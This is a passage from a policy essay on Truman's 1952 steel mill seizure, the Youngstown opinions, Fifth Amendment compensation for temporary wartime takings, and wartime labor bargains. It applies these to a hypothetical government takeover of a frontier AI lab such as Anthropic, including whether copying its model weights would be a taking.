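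The seizure changed very little inside the mills. The companies' presidents stayed on as "operating managers" for the government, and the companies still collected their revenue and could pay dividends. Sawyer had the mills fly the American flag and kept a separate set of books. His leverage came from the power to set wages and other terms of employment. Truman hoped the companies would settle quickly rather than let the government raise wages while it held the mills.

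Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning. He called government operation of the mills "thoroughly distasteful" and said that Congress might prefer another course, though he did not think it had to act immediately. On April 21 he wrote again to say that Congress could reject the seizure. Congress neither approved it nor ended it.

### The lawful routes Truman did not take

The Taft–Hartley Act of 1947 was written for strikes like this one. If a president thought a strike would endanger national health or safety, he could appoint a board of inquiry and then ask a court to forbid the strike for up to 80 days. If there was still no settlement, he had to report to Congress and could recommend further action. The Act had passed over Truman's veto, and Korman reports that his staff never seriously considered using it. They resented the Act, but they also had a fair argument against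 using it. The union had already postponed its strike for 99 days at the government's request, and a court order would have kept its members at work on the old terms. But the order could also have kept the mills running for another 80 days, and the government said the troops needed that steel.

Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 allowed the president to order goods for the armed forces or the Atomic Energy Commission, and to seize a plant that refused or failed to supply them. Government lawyers worried that the section did not mention strikes. The government also rarely bought steel directly, since manufacturers bought it to make the tanks and shells they sold to the government.

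Despite such difficulties, Justice Tom Clark wrote in his opinion in the case that the government could have ordered steel from the mills and had them ship it to weapons makers. He also noted that earlier laws covered only producers that "refused" an order, while this one also covered producers that failed to fill it. That wording seems to fit an owner whose workers are on strike. The procedure could also be fast. In September 1918 the government served a compulsory order on the Federal Enameling & Stamping Company and seized it the same day. Clark was probably right that the government could have ordered the steel, because it started doing so directly on June 12, ten days after it lost the case.

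The Defense Production Act, as it stood in 1952, let the president requisition equipment and take factories through condemnation, the court process the Army had used at S. A. Woods. The government called this "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". That was true on the night of April 8, but by then the dispute had been going on for five months.

Truman could also have asked Congress for a special law, but he thought it would act too slowly. When he did ask, on June 10, Congress refused and requested that he use the Taft–Hartley Act instead. The obstacle was therefore probably opposition rather than delay. That Congress opposes a measure is a poor reason for a president to act without its approval.

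### The lawsuit and the strike

Lawyers for two steel companies were at a judge's house 27 minutes after Truman finished speaking. The next day, another judge refused to block the seizure immediately, and the case passed to Judge David Pine. A government lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told Pine that the courts could not restrain the president, and that only elections and impeachment limited his power in an emergency. The claim appalled much of the administration, and Truman disowned it.

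On April 29 Pine ordered Sawyer to give up the mills. He rejected the government's argument that earlier presidents' seizures of companies justified this one. The ABA Journal quotes him as writing that the government's theory was that "several repetitive, unchallenged, illegal acts sanctify those committed thereafter".

The steelworkers walked out at once. An appeals court voted five to four to suspend Pine's order, and the union sent the strikers back to work at Truman's request. On May 3 union and company leaders met at the White House and had almost reached an agreement when they learned that the Supreme Court would hear the case and had barred the government from raising wages in the meantime. The companies no longer had to fear that Sawyer would impose an increase, so they stopped making concessions. Holding the mills had kept the furnaces going through most of April, but it gave Truman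 little bargaining power once he could not change wages.

The Court ruled against Truman six to three on June 2. He returned the mills immediately, and the workers went on strike again, as Waimberg describes in *Youngstown Steel*. This strike lasted 53 days.

The government had warned that even a ten-day strike would endanger the war effort. By June 17 factories making tanks, trucks and mortar shells had closed or cut their shifts, and on July 22 the Army shut its largest shell plant for lack of steel. Korman, citing David McCullough's biography of Truman, puts the losses at 21 million tons of steel and a third of arms production, but does not say what period the second figure covers. The effect on the troops is less clear. General James Van Fleet, who had commanded them in Korea, reported in 1953 that they had been short of ammunition in the summer and early fall of 1952, but Korman's source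 for this is Truman's own memoirs. The warning was broadly right about the factories, which makes it harder to defend Truman's refusal to use the Taft–Hartley Act even during the strike.

The two sides settled at the White House on July 24. By then Truman was preparing to seize the mills again under the Selective Service Act, and The Delaware Gazette credits this threat with forcing the settlement. The big companies were also under pressure because smaller ones had begun to sign contracts with the union and officials had offered a better price. The workers got 21 cents an hour, by Korman's account, and the companies got $5.20 a ton. These terms were close to those of May 3, and the price was between the two figures from early April.

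### Why six justices ruled against the seizure

Each of the six justices in the majority wrote an opinion. They agreed on the result but gave different answers to the objection that earlier presidents had also seized private industry.

Justice Hugo Black, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, first explained why the steel companies could not simply wait and sue for money. He doubted they would be paid, because earlier cases suggested the government might owe nothing for property its officials had taken unlawfully. The damage to a running business would also be hard to measure. If he was right about the earlier cases, owners had the weakest claim to payment when the president had no authority to take their property, so an order returning the mills was their best protection.

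On the main issue, Black held that the president's power had to come from a statute or from the Constitution. The government did not claim that a statute authorized the seizure. Command of the armed forces did not cover labor disputes at home, which Black called "a job for the Nation's lawmakers, not for its military authorities". The president's duty to execute the laws did not authorize the seizure either, because Truman's order was itself like a law, which only Congress could make. The order set out a policy, gave reasons for it and authorized an official to make further rules.

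Black answered the earlier seizures in one sentence, saying that even if other presidents had taken companies without permission from Congress, it had not lost its power to make the laws. This rule is easy to apply, but it leaves a president very little room to act before Congress can meet. Justice William Douglas took a similar view and added that the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes. Since only Congress can raise revenue, he reasoned, only Congress can authorize a taking or approve one afterwards.

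Felix Frankfurter took the earlier seizures more seriously. He accepted that a long and unbroken practice, which Congress knew about and never questioned, could help show what powers the president has. In *United States v. Midwest Oil Co.* (1915), the Court had let President Taft withdraw public oil lands from sale because presidents had done so 252 times in 80 years. Frankfurter found only three seizures like Truman's, all ordered by Roosevelt between June and December 1941 without a declared war or a statute. President Wilson, by contrast, had claimed to act under laws passed by Congress.

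Frankfurter also found that Congress had authorized seizures at least 16 times since 1916, each time with limits. Some laws had an expiry date, and others allowed seizure only if war had been declared or the owner had refused to supply the government. In 1947, while Congress was writing the Taft–Hartley Act, the House rejected a general seizure power by more than three to one. Senator Robert Taft explained that Congress could pass an emergency law if a particular strike required one. Frankfurter concluded that lawmakers had in effect told the president not to seize companies without asking Congress first.

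This argument has an obvious weakness, since a rejected amendment is not a law. In 1941 the House had also rejected Senator Connally's amendment on plant seizures, and several opponents said the president already had the power. But the record from 1947 is much clearer, because Taft said why Congress was withholding the power and what the president should do instead.

Justice Robert Jackson's opinion has become more famous than Black's. He argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done, and described three situations:

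1. **Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication.** The president's power is at its greatest, because he has his own powers and everything that Congress can delegate.
2. **Congress has neither granted nor denied the power.** The president must rely on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority. The result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
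3. **The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress.** His power is at "its lowest ebb", and a court can uphold him only by finding that Congress has no control over the matter.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had already covered the subject in the three laws that Truman did not use. Judges and lawyers have since applied Jackson's scheme to other disputes over presidential power, including those involving President Nixon.

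The earlier seizures were awkward for Jackson, who as attorney general in 1941 had publicly defended the takeover of North American Aviation. He now said that seizure was different because the company had direct contracts with the government, its owners had all but consented, and the strike broke the union's own agreement. He also called it "entirely consistent with congressional policy", although Frankfurter counted it among the three seizures that no statute authorized. Jackson was more convincing when he wrote that his earlier arguments as a government lawyer should not bind him as a judge.

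Jackson also compared the American system with Britain's, where Parliament had granted ministers their wartime powers and could dismiss them. He thought emergency powers were safe only if someone other than the executive controlled them. He suspected that they "would tend to kindle emergencies" if a president could claim them for himself.

Clark and Justice Harold Burton decided the case more narrowly. Burton relied on the procedures that Congress had provided in 1947. Clark, another former attorney general, believed that the president had extensive powers in a grave emergency but had to follow any procedure Congress had laid down for dealing with it. He relied mainly on *Little v. Barreme* (1804), in which the Court held that the president could not order the seizure of a ship sailing from a French port because Congress had authorized the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports. The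 British judges in *De Keyser* had reasoned similarly.

### The dissent and its precedents

Chief Justice Fred Vinson dissented, joined by Justices Stanley Reed and Sherman Minton. He argued that Truman was carrying out the wishes of Congress, which since June 1950 had voted $130 billion for defense and military aid and ordered the government to hold down prices. In Vinson's view, a strike would have wrecked the weapons program and the companies' price increase would have undone the price controls, so Truman seized the mills to save both until Congress could decide what to do. Vinson said the majority had reduced the president to a "messenger-boy".

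Vinson backed this with a long list of occasions when presidents had acted without a specific law. Many have little to do with taking over a company, such as Jefferson's Louisiana Purchase and Roosevelt's occupation of Iceland. The list also includes Wilson's seizure of the railroads, although Congress had authorized it. The closest cases are Lincoln's seizure of railroad and telegraph lines near Washington at the start of the Civil War, and Roosevelt's plant seizures before June 1943. The Montgomery Ward case helped him less, because the appeals court had relied on the 1943 Act and the Supreme Court had later set its ruling aside.

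Vinson's best evidence was what members of Congress had said about earlier seizure bills. The sponsors of the 1862 bill authorizing railroad seizures said they were only confirming a power Lincoln already had, and Connally said much the same about his 1943 bill. This evidence answers Black well, since it shows that some legislators had also accepted the power. It is weaker against Frankfurter and Jackson, because those earlier Congresses were supporting a wartime president, while the Congress of 1947 had refused to grant the power.

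Vinson also pointed out that no law forbade the seizure, and that Truman had promised to obey Congress if it objected. But under Vinson's approach, a president could seize companies without first persuading Congress to permit it. Opponents would then need a majority in Congress to pass a law stopping him, and he could veto it.

### What had changed since 1945

For most of the Second World War, Roosevelt had a declaration of war, and from June 1943 he also had a statute that allowed seizures. Truman had neither: Congress never declared war in Korea, and the seizure power in the 1943 Act had expired at the end of 1946. The Taft–Hartley Act had replaced it with delay, negotiation and a report to Congress. The government's lawyers did not rely on the powers that come with a declaration of war, but they did argue that Truman could seize the mills because he had sent troops who needed steel. Jackson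 found this alarming because it would let a president gain power over industry at home by starting a military operation abroad.

The government's account of the shortage was also easier to doubt. Truman had told Congress that it need not act immediately, and the companies' lawyer, John W. Davis, argued that the effects of a strike would be temporary. But the companies filed no evidence against the government's sworn statements. In one, Defense Secretary Robert Lovett said that 84% of the country's output of certain alloy steels went into military products. Vinson complained that the majority had treated the emergency as irrelevant, and Black did treat it that way in his opinion.

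Truman was also unpopular. Korman writes that his popularity plummeted in his last two years in office, as the war brought a draft, inflation and price controls, and some Americans called it "Harry's War". Only one large newspaper supported the seizure, while the New York Daily News ran the headline "Truman Does a Hitler". Some members of Congress called for his impeachment, and the companies added to the pressure with full-page advertisements. In most wartime seizures the company had cooperated, but the steel companies had rejected the board's terms and had the money and motive to fight.

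The change in the law since 1945 explains the votes better than politics or the hostile press does. Roosevelt and Truman had appointed all nine justices, and eight were Democrats. Before the seizure, Vinson had privately told Truman that the Court would probably uphold it. The hostile press may still have made it easier for the other justices to rule against a president whom many of them knew.

### What the ruling forbids

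Justice Black's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court is broad, but he needed the votes of justices who had narrower reasons. All six justices in the majority clearly agreed that a president cannot seize companies on his constitutional authority alone to keep a labor dispute from stopping production, when Congress has provided other methods and declined to permit seizure. They did not agree on what he could do in other circumstances.

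| Justices | Vote on the seizure | Could a president ever seize a company without a statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Black, Douglas | Unlawful | No, except perhaps in military operations |
| Jackson | Unlawful | Perhaps, if Congress has been silent |
| Frankfurter | Unlawful | Left open where Congress has not legislated |
| Burton | Unlawful | Left open for an invasion or total war |
| Clark | Unlawful | Yes, in a grave emergency for which Congress has set no procedure |
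| Vinson, Reed, Minton | Lawful | Yes, to save programs that Congress has enacted until it can act |

Four of the nine justices thought the president had some power to seize companies without a statute, and only two came close to denying any such power. Frankfurter left open the possibility of a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it.

The ruling does not limit what Congress can authorize. Black wrote that Congress's power to permit the taking of private property was "beyond question", and Jackson thought a seizure authorized by statute would be very hard to challenge. The case also did not concern priority orders or allocations, which the Defense Production Act already allowed.

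A president who seized a frontier AI lab without citing a statute would lose under Black's reasoning. Under the narrower opinions, the outcome would depend on whether and how Congress had already dealt with the kind of emergency he described. The steel companies got their mills back on the day of the ruling, eight weeks after the seizure. A lab that won its case might not recover everything, because eight weeks would be long enough for officials to copy its model weights.

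## Paying for what is taken

Truman had to return the steel mills because no law authorized him to take them. When Congress has authorized a seizure, the owners must wait for the government to finish with their property, and their main protection is payment. The Fifth Amendment requires "just compensation" but gives no method for calculating it. For a permanent taking, courts usually start from market value. But most wartime seizures were temporary, and there was no market in one-year leases of railroads or coal mines. Congress and the courts tried several other measures, which give very different amounts for an AI lab.

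### The railroad formula of 1918

The railroads' income guarantee was based on their average operating income for the three years to June 1917. A railroad that paid for approved new equipment or track during federal control also earned a return on the cost, at a rate the president chose. In the Federal Control Act, U.S. Congress (1918) therefore set the most that the president could agree to pay each year at:

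(I₁ + I₂ + I₃) ÷ 3 + r × B

I₁, I₂ and I₃ are the three yearly incomes, B is the cost of the additions, and r is the president's rate. A railroad that had earned $8 million, $10 million and $12 million could receive up to $10 million a year. If it spent $5 million on new cars and the rate was 6%, it would receive another $300,000. The government kept any income above the guarantee.

A company could refuse the president's offer. The government could then pay it up to 90% of the estimated compensation while three referees considered its claim, and either side could later take the claim to the Court of Claims. Congress also expected the average to be "plainly inequitable" for some railroads, such as those that had been in receivership or had made improvements that had not yet raised their income. The president could agree to pay these railroads whatever amount he thought just.

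A small railroad, the Marion & Rye Valley Railway, in effect asked the courts to treat the average as a right when it claimed $14,425.94 for the first six months of federal control. The government had sent it a few general notices but no specific orders, and the company had run its trains and kept its earnings as before. The referees awarded it half a year's average income anyway. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marion & Rye Valley Railway Company v. United States* (1926), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the average-income formula "did not establish a rule of compensation". Without an agreement, a railroad had to prove what it had lost, and this one received nothing because it had lost nothing. A government that took legal control of an AI lab but left it to operate as before might also owe nothing.

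### What a temporary occupier owes

During the Second World War, the government took temporary use of many buildings, a year at a time. General Motors had a twenty-year lease on a Chicago warehouse, which it had fitted out for car parts. In June 1942 the government took about 93,000 square feet of it, and the company cleared the space in eleven days. A jury awarded $38,597.86, roughly the normal rent for empty floor space. General Motors offered to prove that moving out had cost more than $46,000 and that it had lost more than $31,000 in fixtures. It still owed its landlord about $40,000 in rent for the year.

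In *United States v. General Motors Corp.* (1945), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the jury had used the wrong measure of compensation for the government's temporary taking of a warehouse. The government owed the rent a long-term tenant would charge someone who wanted a working warehouse briefly and at once. The company could not add its moving costs to that rent, but it could use them as evidence of the higher price. The government also had to pay separately for the fixtures. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, officials could take any property for short, renewable terms and leave the owner with most of the cost. The Court still refused to count lost goodwill or damage to the business.

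Four years later, in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court changed its mind about goodwill. The Army took over a family laundry in Omaha from November 1942 to March 1946 to wash soldiers' clothes. The laundry had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. A jury awarded $70,000 a year in rent and almost $46,000 for extra wear on the machinery. The family also wanted payment for its "trade routes", meaning its customer lists and its customers' habit of using it. Five of the nine justices agreed that the laundry could claim for them.

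Justice Frankfurter reasoned that an owner who loses a building permanently can usually move the business and keep most of its customers. The Kimball family could not sensibly buy a second laundry, because the Army might return theirs at any time. Justice Douglas, dissenting, objected that the Army wanted a laundry and had no use for the customers. He also found it strange that the government should pay for lost customers after a temporary taking but not after a permanent one. Frankfurter's reasoning is convincing only if an owner who loses a building permanently can in fact move the business.

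Frankfurter suggested several ways to measure this going-concern value, the worth of a business beyond its physical assets. One was to take the profit a buyer would expect and subtract a normal return on the physical property. For a single year of government control this is:

P − r × K

P is the expected profit, K is the investment in physical property, and r is a normal rate of return. Frankfurter added that even a business losing money could have going-concern value, and that its gross income might help to show this. But the owner had to prove with solid evidence that a buyer would pay for that value, and could claim only for the period of control. The Court rejected the laundry's proposal to compare the plant's market value before and after that period.

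A tenant's claim is more limited. Under *United States v. Petty Motor Co.* (1946), as the U.S. Supreme Court summarized it, a tenant gets the value of the remaining lease minus the rent it would have paid. If the lease ends automatically when the government takes the property, the tenant gets nothing. AI labs rent most of their chips, so a lab that rents at the market price might receive very little for losing them. A more expensive contract would not increase the compensation. In *L. Vogelstein & Co., Inc. v. United States* (1923), the Court required a dealer to accept the market price for copper that had cost it more under long-term contracts.

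### Who pays for losses during government control

The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 while the government held its mine in 1943. The government argued that it had not taken the mine. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that it had. Officials had made the managers agree to act as government agents, required every mine to fly the American flag, and put up signs reading "United States Property".

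The justices disagreed about who should bear the loss. Justice Black and three others thought that the government, having chosen to run the business, should take its profits and its losses, even if the mine might have lost more without the seizure. Justice Reed thought the government should pay only for losses it had caused, and the four dissenters would have awarded Pewee nothing. Reed's vote decided the case, and Pewee received $2,241.26, mainly for extra payments to miners that the War Labor Board had called for. Time reported that the ruling left the government open to claims worth millions of dollars.

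For some AI companies, the difference between Black's rule and Reed's would be billions of dollars. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg 2026) reports that Elon Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. If the government had run the company that year with the same result, it would have owed $6.4 billion under Black's rule, but nothing under Reed's for losses that xAI would have made anyway. Reed's rule seems fairer, because Black's could leave the owners of a failing business better off than if the government had never stepped in. But Reed's rule requires a court to estimate how the company would have done on its own, which is difficult in an industry that changes so quickly.

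### What a year of Anthropic would cost

Anthropic is the easiest lab to use as an example, because it has published accounts and a share price. Suppose the government lawfully controls it for the whole of 2027 and then returns it. The calculations below rest on these assumptions:

- **Company value.** Anthropic is worth about $1.74 trillion. Its shares opened at $111.50 on November 19, 2026, which valued it at just over $2 trillion, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*. They closed at just over $97, as Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reported, and the estimate scales the opening value down to match.
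- **Base period.** The three years end in June 2026, six months before the takeover, as they did for the railroads.
- **Profit.** Expected profit means revenue multiplied by the adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and non-cash donations.
- **Physical property.** The normal return on it (r × K) is zero, because Anthropic rents most of its computers.
- **Timing.** The figures ignore tax, interest and discounting.

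The three-year formula would pay Anthropic's owners nothing. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports operating losses of $2.1 billion in the first half of 2025 and $693 million in the first half of 2026. The company's adjusted margin was negative in every quarter before the second quarter of 2026, but even if it had broken even in the other four half-years, it would have lost an average of about $0.9 billion a year. Its net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 is a poor guide here because $72.4 billion of it was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes.

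**Going-concern value.** In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. A full year at that rate would bring $67.2 billion in revenue and $7.4 billion in profit. If revenue doubled and the margin returned to the second quarter's 19%, the annual profit would be $25.5 billion. Both profit figures are somewhat high because the adjusted margin leaves out stock-based pay, which is a real cost.

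**Rental value.** Nobody rents out frontier labs, so the nearest guide is the rent awarded for the Omaha laundry. Douglas wrote that the award for rent and repairs over three years and seven months came to almost half the plant's market value. That puts the rent alone at between 11% and 12% of the plant's value each year. At 11.5% of $1.74 trillion, renting Anthropic for a year would cost about $200 billion. This assumes that the rate for a laundry plant also suits a whole company.

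| Method | Calculation | Payment for one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1918 formula | Average operating income, July 2023 to June 2026 | Nothing |
| Going-concern value, no growth | $67.2 billion × 11% | $7.4 billion |
| Going-concern value, revenue doubles | $134.4 billion × 19% | $25.5 billion |
| Rent at the laundry's rate | $1.74 trillion × 11.5% | $200 billion |

The $200 billion rent is too high. It is about three times Anthropic's yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate, which is more than anyone would pay to run the company for one year. Investors value the shares mostly for profits they expect after 2027, and they would still have a claim to those profits when the government left. The share price is also a rough measure of the whole company's value, because it comes from trading in a small part of the company. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump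 in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), which was about 5% of the company's value at the offering price.

The 1918 formula errs in the other direction, partly because it would underpay a fast-growing company. If a company's income rises by 5% a year, its average over three years is about 91% of what it will earn in the next. If its income doubles every year, the average is only 29%. Anthropic has grown much faster. Fortune (2026) reported that its quarterly revenue rose from $787 million to more than $11.5 billion in a year.

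Research spending makes the problem worse. A lab generally records the cost of training a model as an immediate expense, even though the model may bring in money later, just as the Omaha laundry did with the cost of winning customers. The formula would fail for OpenAI too. The company spent $34 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13 billion, according to *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026), yet investors valued it at $852 billion the following March (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

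The Congress of 1918 would probably have treated a company like this as one of its exceptions. But the exception contains no formula for compensation, so the president and the company would have to negotiate the amount.

The going-concern figures make the most sense if Anthropic returns to its owners in the same competitive position, which is a big assumption. If rivals overtook it during the year and its value fell by 10%, shareholders would lose about $174 billion. They might recover little of this, since the Court in the laundry case refused to compare market values before and after the period of control and limited payment to that period. For a lab in a close race, damage that lasts beyond the year could easily be the largest cost of the takeover.

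### Whether copying the weights is a taking

The government could also copy the company's model weights without taking control of the company. No court appears to have decided whether this would be a taking. The closest precedent is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), a dispute about pesticide research.

Monsanto had to submit health and safety data to the Environmental Protection Agency to get permission to sell its pesticides. The agency could use the data to assess competitors' products and could publish some of it. The U.S. Supreme Court held that trade secrets protected by state law are property under the Fifth Amendment. It defined a trade secret as information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. A lab's unpublished model weights fit this description well.

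The Court then considered what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it handed over each set of data:

| Date of submission | What the law provided | Would later use or disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | No promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 22, 1972, to September 30, 1978 | A promise of confidentiality for trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise |
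| October 1, 1978, onward | Notice of how the agency could use and disclose the data | No, within those terms |

The Court called it "irrelevant" that Monsanto could still use its own data after disclosure. A trade secret is valuable because other people don't have it, so an owner can lose the property while keeping every copy. This is the best argument that copying weights is a taking. A lab could add that it sells access to its models, and a government with its own copy would no longer need to pay for access.

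The government's best reply is that the Court was concerned with competitors. If officials kept the copy secret and used it only for government work, the lab would keep its advantage over its rivals. A lab that had never sold to the government might struggle to show any loss, and without one it would receive nothing under the Marion & Rye Valley ruling. The government could also warn labs by law that it may copy their future models, as it had warned Monsanto by 1978.

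Such a warning alone would probably not be enough. Monsanto had submitted its data voluntarily in return for permission to sell pesticides, and the Court relied on that exchange while rejecting the agency's broader argument that Congress could simply override state property rights. A law that made copying a condition of selling a model would therefore be safer for the government than one that gave the lab nothing in return.

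Why officials copy a model should also matter. If they use the copy instead of paying for access, that looks like a taking, and fair payment might be the price of a license. The lab's case for payment is weaker if officials only inspect the model for dangers and then delete the copy, and strongest if they give the weights to a rival or publish them.

If disclosure destroyed the weights' value, the Monsanto ruling suggests the government would owe the loss in their market value. This could be far less than the value of the company, because labs replace their models often. Suppose disclosure halved Anthropic's revenue for six months, until it released a better model. At the third-quarter rate, it would lose $16.8 billion in sales. If it saved half of that in computing costs, its loss would be $8.4 billion, or about 0.5% of the company's value. The loss would be much larger if the weights helped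 rivals build better models, but the lab would have to prove that they had.

Rental value makes little sense as compensation for weights that the government has copied, because rent is paid for property that the owner gets back. When the Army returned a laundry, everyone could see that the Army had left, but a lab could not easily check that officials had deleted every copy of its weights. A court might therefore have to treat even a short seizure of the weights as permanent.

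## How democracies won and lost consent for control

Compensation may satisfy owners, but a government that controls industry also needs the legislature to pass laws and vote money, the public to put up with taxes and shortages, and managers and workers to keep producing. These groups often disagreed. In 1943 Congress strengthened the government's power to seize coal mines, but the miners went on strike anyway. In 1952 the steelworkers were willing to work under government control, but Congress refused to authorize it.

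### Laws passed in advance

President Wilson took over the railroads under a 1916 law, and British ministers took over Short Brothers under a regulation that MPs had debated two years earlier. The owners could still argue about how much they were paid, but they had little chance of successfully challenging the government's authority. Truman had no such law when he seized the steel mills in 1952, so a wage dispute turned into a fight over presidential power, and people who cared little about the price of steel sided with the companies.

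The United States also had two years to prepare before Pearl Harbor, and *Problems and Policies of Dispute Settlement and Wage Stabilization* (Chalmers and Derber, 1950) describes how the government used them to experiment. Its first labor board could only mediate and recommend terms. The board kept strikes low for eight months, then largely stopped working when the CIO, one of the two main union federations, withdrew. When the government set up a stronger board in 1942, unions and employers agreed in advance to accept its decisions.

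Having a law in place before a seizure did not guarantee public support. Roosevelt had a statute that at least arguably covered Montgomery Ward, but most people in the Gallup poll still thought the seizure was a mistake.

### A threat that people could see

Chalmers and Derber think the economic case for controlling all prices and wages was strong by the fall of 1941. But Americans still disagreed about entering the war, and both unions and employers opposed government interference in their bargaining. After Pearl Harbor, Congress declared war on Japan with only one vote against. It passed a price-control law in January 1942 but did not order general wage controls until October. Chalmers and Derber think wage controls should have come by the spring of 1942, though they acknowledge that the public may not have been ready.

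Union leaders were quicker than workers to give up strikes after Pearl Harbor. Glaberman's *Wartime Strikes* mentions a small welders' union that called off a national strike on December 7 and called it again the next day.

Governments also silenced some of the people who objected. In *How War Amplified Federal Power in the Twentieth Century* (1999), an essay for the Foundation for Economic Education, the economist Robert Higgs writes that the Sedition Act of 1918 threatened people who criticized the government or its mobilization with up to 20 years in prison. Public quiet in 1918 is therefore poor evidence of consent. In the Second World War, the government confined about 112,000 people of Japanese ancestry in camps, which makes it hard to accept Chalmers and Derber's claim that it respected civil liberties unusually well. Still, companies and workers openly opposed economic controls in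 the 1940s through strikes, lawsuits and hostile advertising, so their cooperation is better evidence of consent.

### Sharing the burden

An excess profits tax takes some or all of the profit that a company makes above a normal level, which officials often base on its earnings before the war. At Britain's rate of 100%, a company that normally earned £1 million and made £1.5 million in wartime kept none of the extra £500,000. The tax was a good answer to complaints that shareholders were getting rich from the war, but it left companies with little financial reason to cut costs.

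The United States had an excess profits tax in both world wars. According to Duncan (2017), a review of the historian Mark Wilson's book *Destructive Creation*, the tax made war work less predictable for companies in World War II, but General Motors, Du Pont and other large firms found loopholes that reduced their tax bills. Corporate profits after tax still rose as the country mobilized. The tax probably did more to answer accusations of profiteering than to prevent large profits.

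Ordinary people also made sacrifices. By Higgs's figures, the number of income tax returns rose from 15 million in 1940 to 50 million in 1945, and the top rate reached 94%. Officials rationed scarce consumer goods. But Gropman notes that consumer spending rose during the war in the United States and in no other country that was fighting. Chalmers and Derber add that no large group of civilians had to accept a much lower standard of living. The country had started with many unemployed workers and idle factories, so it could produce weapons without taking much away from consumers. A government that imposed controls on an economy already at full capacity would have to ask consumers to give up more.

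The draft was a much heavier burden. More than 12 million Americans served in the armed forces. Higgs argues in an article for the Independent Institute that conscription did more than anything else to determine how the government organized the wartime economy. Congress put its 1940 power to seize plants in the same law as the draft, and Britain's Act of May 1940 covered both people and property. An owner who refused a war order had a weak moral case when other people had no choice about fighting.

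Voluntary sacrifice was harder to sustain than compulsory sacrifice. In 1942 the United Automobile Workers gave up some overtime pay as a patriotic gesture. A rival union, the Machinists, kept that pay and campaigned on the difference, and aircraft workers chose the Machinists in a series of elections (Lichtenstein, *Defending the No-Strike Pledge*, Radical America). The defeated leaders then asked the government to make every union give up the same pay, and Roosevelt did.

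### Industry's part in running the controls

Industrialists held senior posts at the War Production Board (WPB), many of them as dollar-a-year men, and railroad executives ran the railroads for the government in 1918. They knew what a factory or a rail yard could do, and companies were more likely to trust rules that came from people they knew. But in June 1942, Truman's Senate committee concluded that the WPB's industrialists could not escape a "subconscious gravitation to their own industries" and had delayed war production.

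Involving managers also did little to win them over when the dispute was about who would pay. In 1952, the steel companies' presidents kept running their mills after the government seized them, but the companies still sued.

### The bargain with the unions

In December 1941 union and business leaders met at Roosevelt's request. They agreed to ban strikes and lockouts and to let a new National War Labor Board settle their disputes. The board had four members each from unions, employers and the public. The leaders could not agree on whether workers should have to belong to a union, so they left that question to the board.

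The unions had given up strikes, their strongest weapon, without getting any promise about wages or prices. Their leaders worried that workers would stop paying dues to a union that could not strike. The National War Labor Board responded with "maintenance of membership", which it explained in a summary of its decisions (National War Labor Board, 1943). Workers who were already union members, or who joined later, had to stay in the union for the length of the contract or risk losing their jobs. Later orders generally gave members 15 days to leave before this rule bound them. The board refused to order companies to hire only union members or to make every employee join.

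In the Walker Turner Company case of April 1942, employers' representatives objected that workers had never agreed to this condition when they joined, and that elected representatives should decide such an important question. The complaint was fair, because Congress had not voted on the policy. But the employers stayed on the board. Chalmers and Derber think both sides feared the government would impose something worse if they left.

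The public members usually cast the deciding vote, but they knew that either side could walk out, so they looked for terms that both could tolerate. In July 1942 the board adopted a limit on general wage increases, known as the Little Steel formula. In the 21 months before general wage controls began in October 1942, manufacturing wage rates rose 17% and consumer prices rose 18.1%. Over the next 34 months, wage rates rose 13.9% and prices rose 8.7%. Chalmers and Derber call the policy a success. Both had worked for the board, but these figures are good evidence for their view. Price controls and rationing also helped slow the increases.

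The effect of the no-strike pledge is harder to judge. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 14,781 strikes and other stoppages during the war, involving 6.7 million workers and 36.3 million lost working days. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which ran union elections, credited the pledge with keeping the number of strikers well below that of 1917. This was true at first. About 6.3% of employed workers went on strike in 1917 and 2.8% in 1942, but the figure reached 6.9% in 1943, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Strikes in 1943* (1944).

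The 1943 strikes lasted five days on average, compared with 18 in 1941, and together took up only 0.15% of working time. Coal miners accounted for more than two-thirds of the lost time. National union leaders mostly kept the no-strike pledge, but their members broke it by striking without permission. More than half of the strikes were about wages, and delays at the War Labor Board were a major cause of at least 300.

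A local union president in Cleveland who had led one of these strikes at an aircraft engine plant told a superior, "I wasn't elected by those people to win the war," according to Lichtenstein. The War Labor Board punished unions that did not control their members. It refused maintenance of membership to an AFL union at General Electric in Buffalo because of a strike that had lasted a few hours, according to *The World War II and post-war strike wave*. In 1944 the automobile workers' national leaders began suspending local officials who defended unauthorized strikes, and companies fired or disciplined hundreds of members.

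Union leaders consented more fully than workers did, and had better reasons to. Union membership rose from about 9 million to 15 million during the war, and their dues were secure. The bargain still kept production going, because leaders could speak for their members and had some power to discipline them. A government that took over an AI lab could make a similar bargain only if someone could speak for the lab's researchers.

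### The Truman Committee

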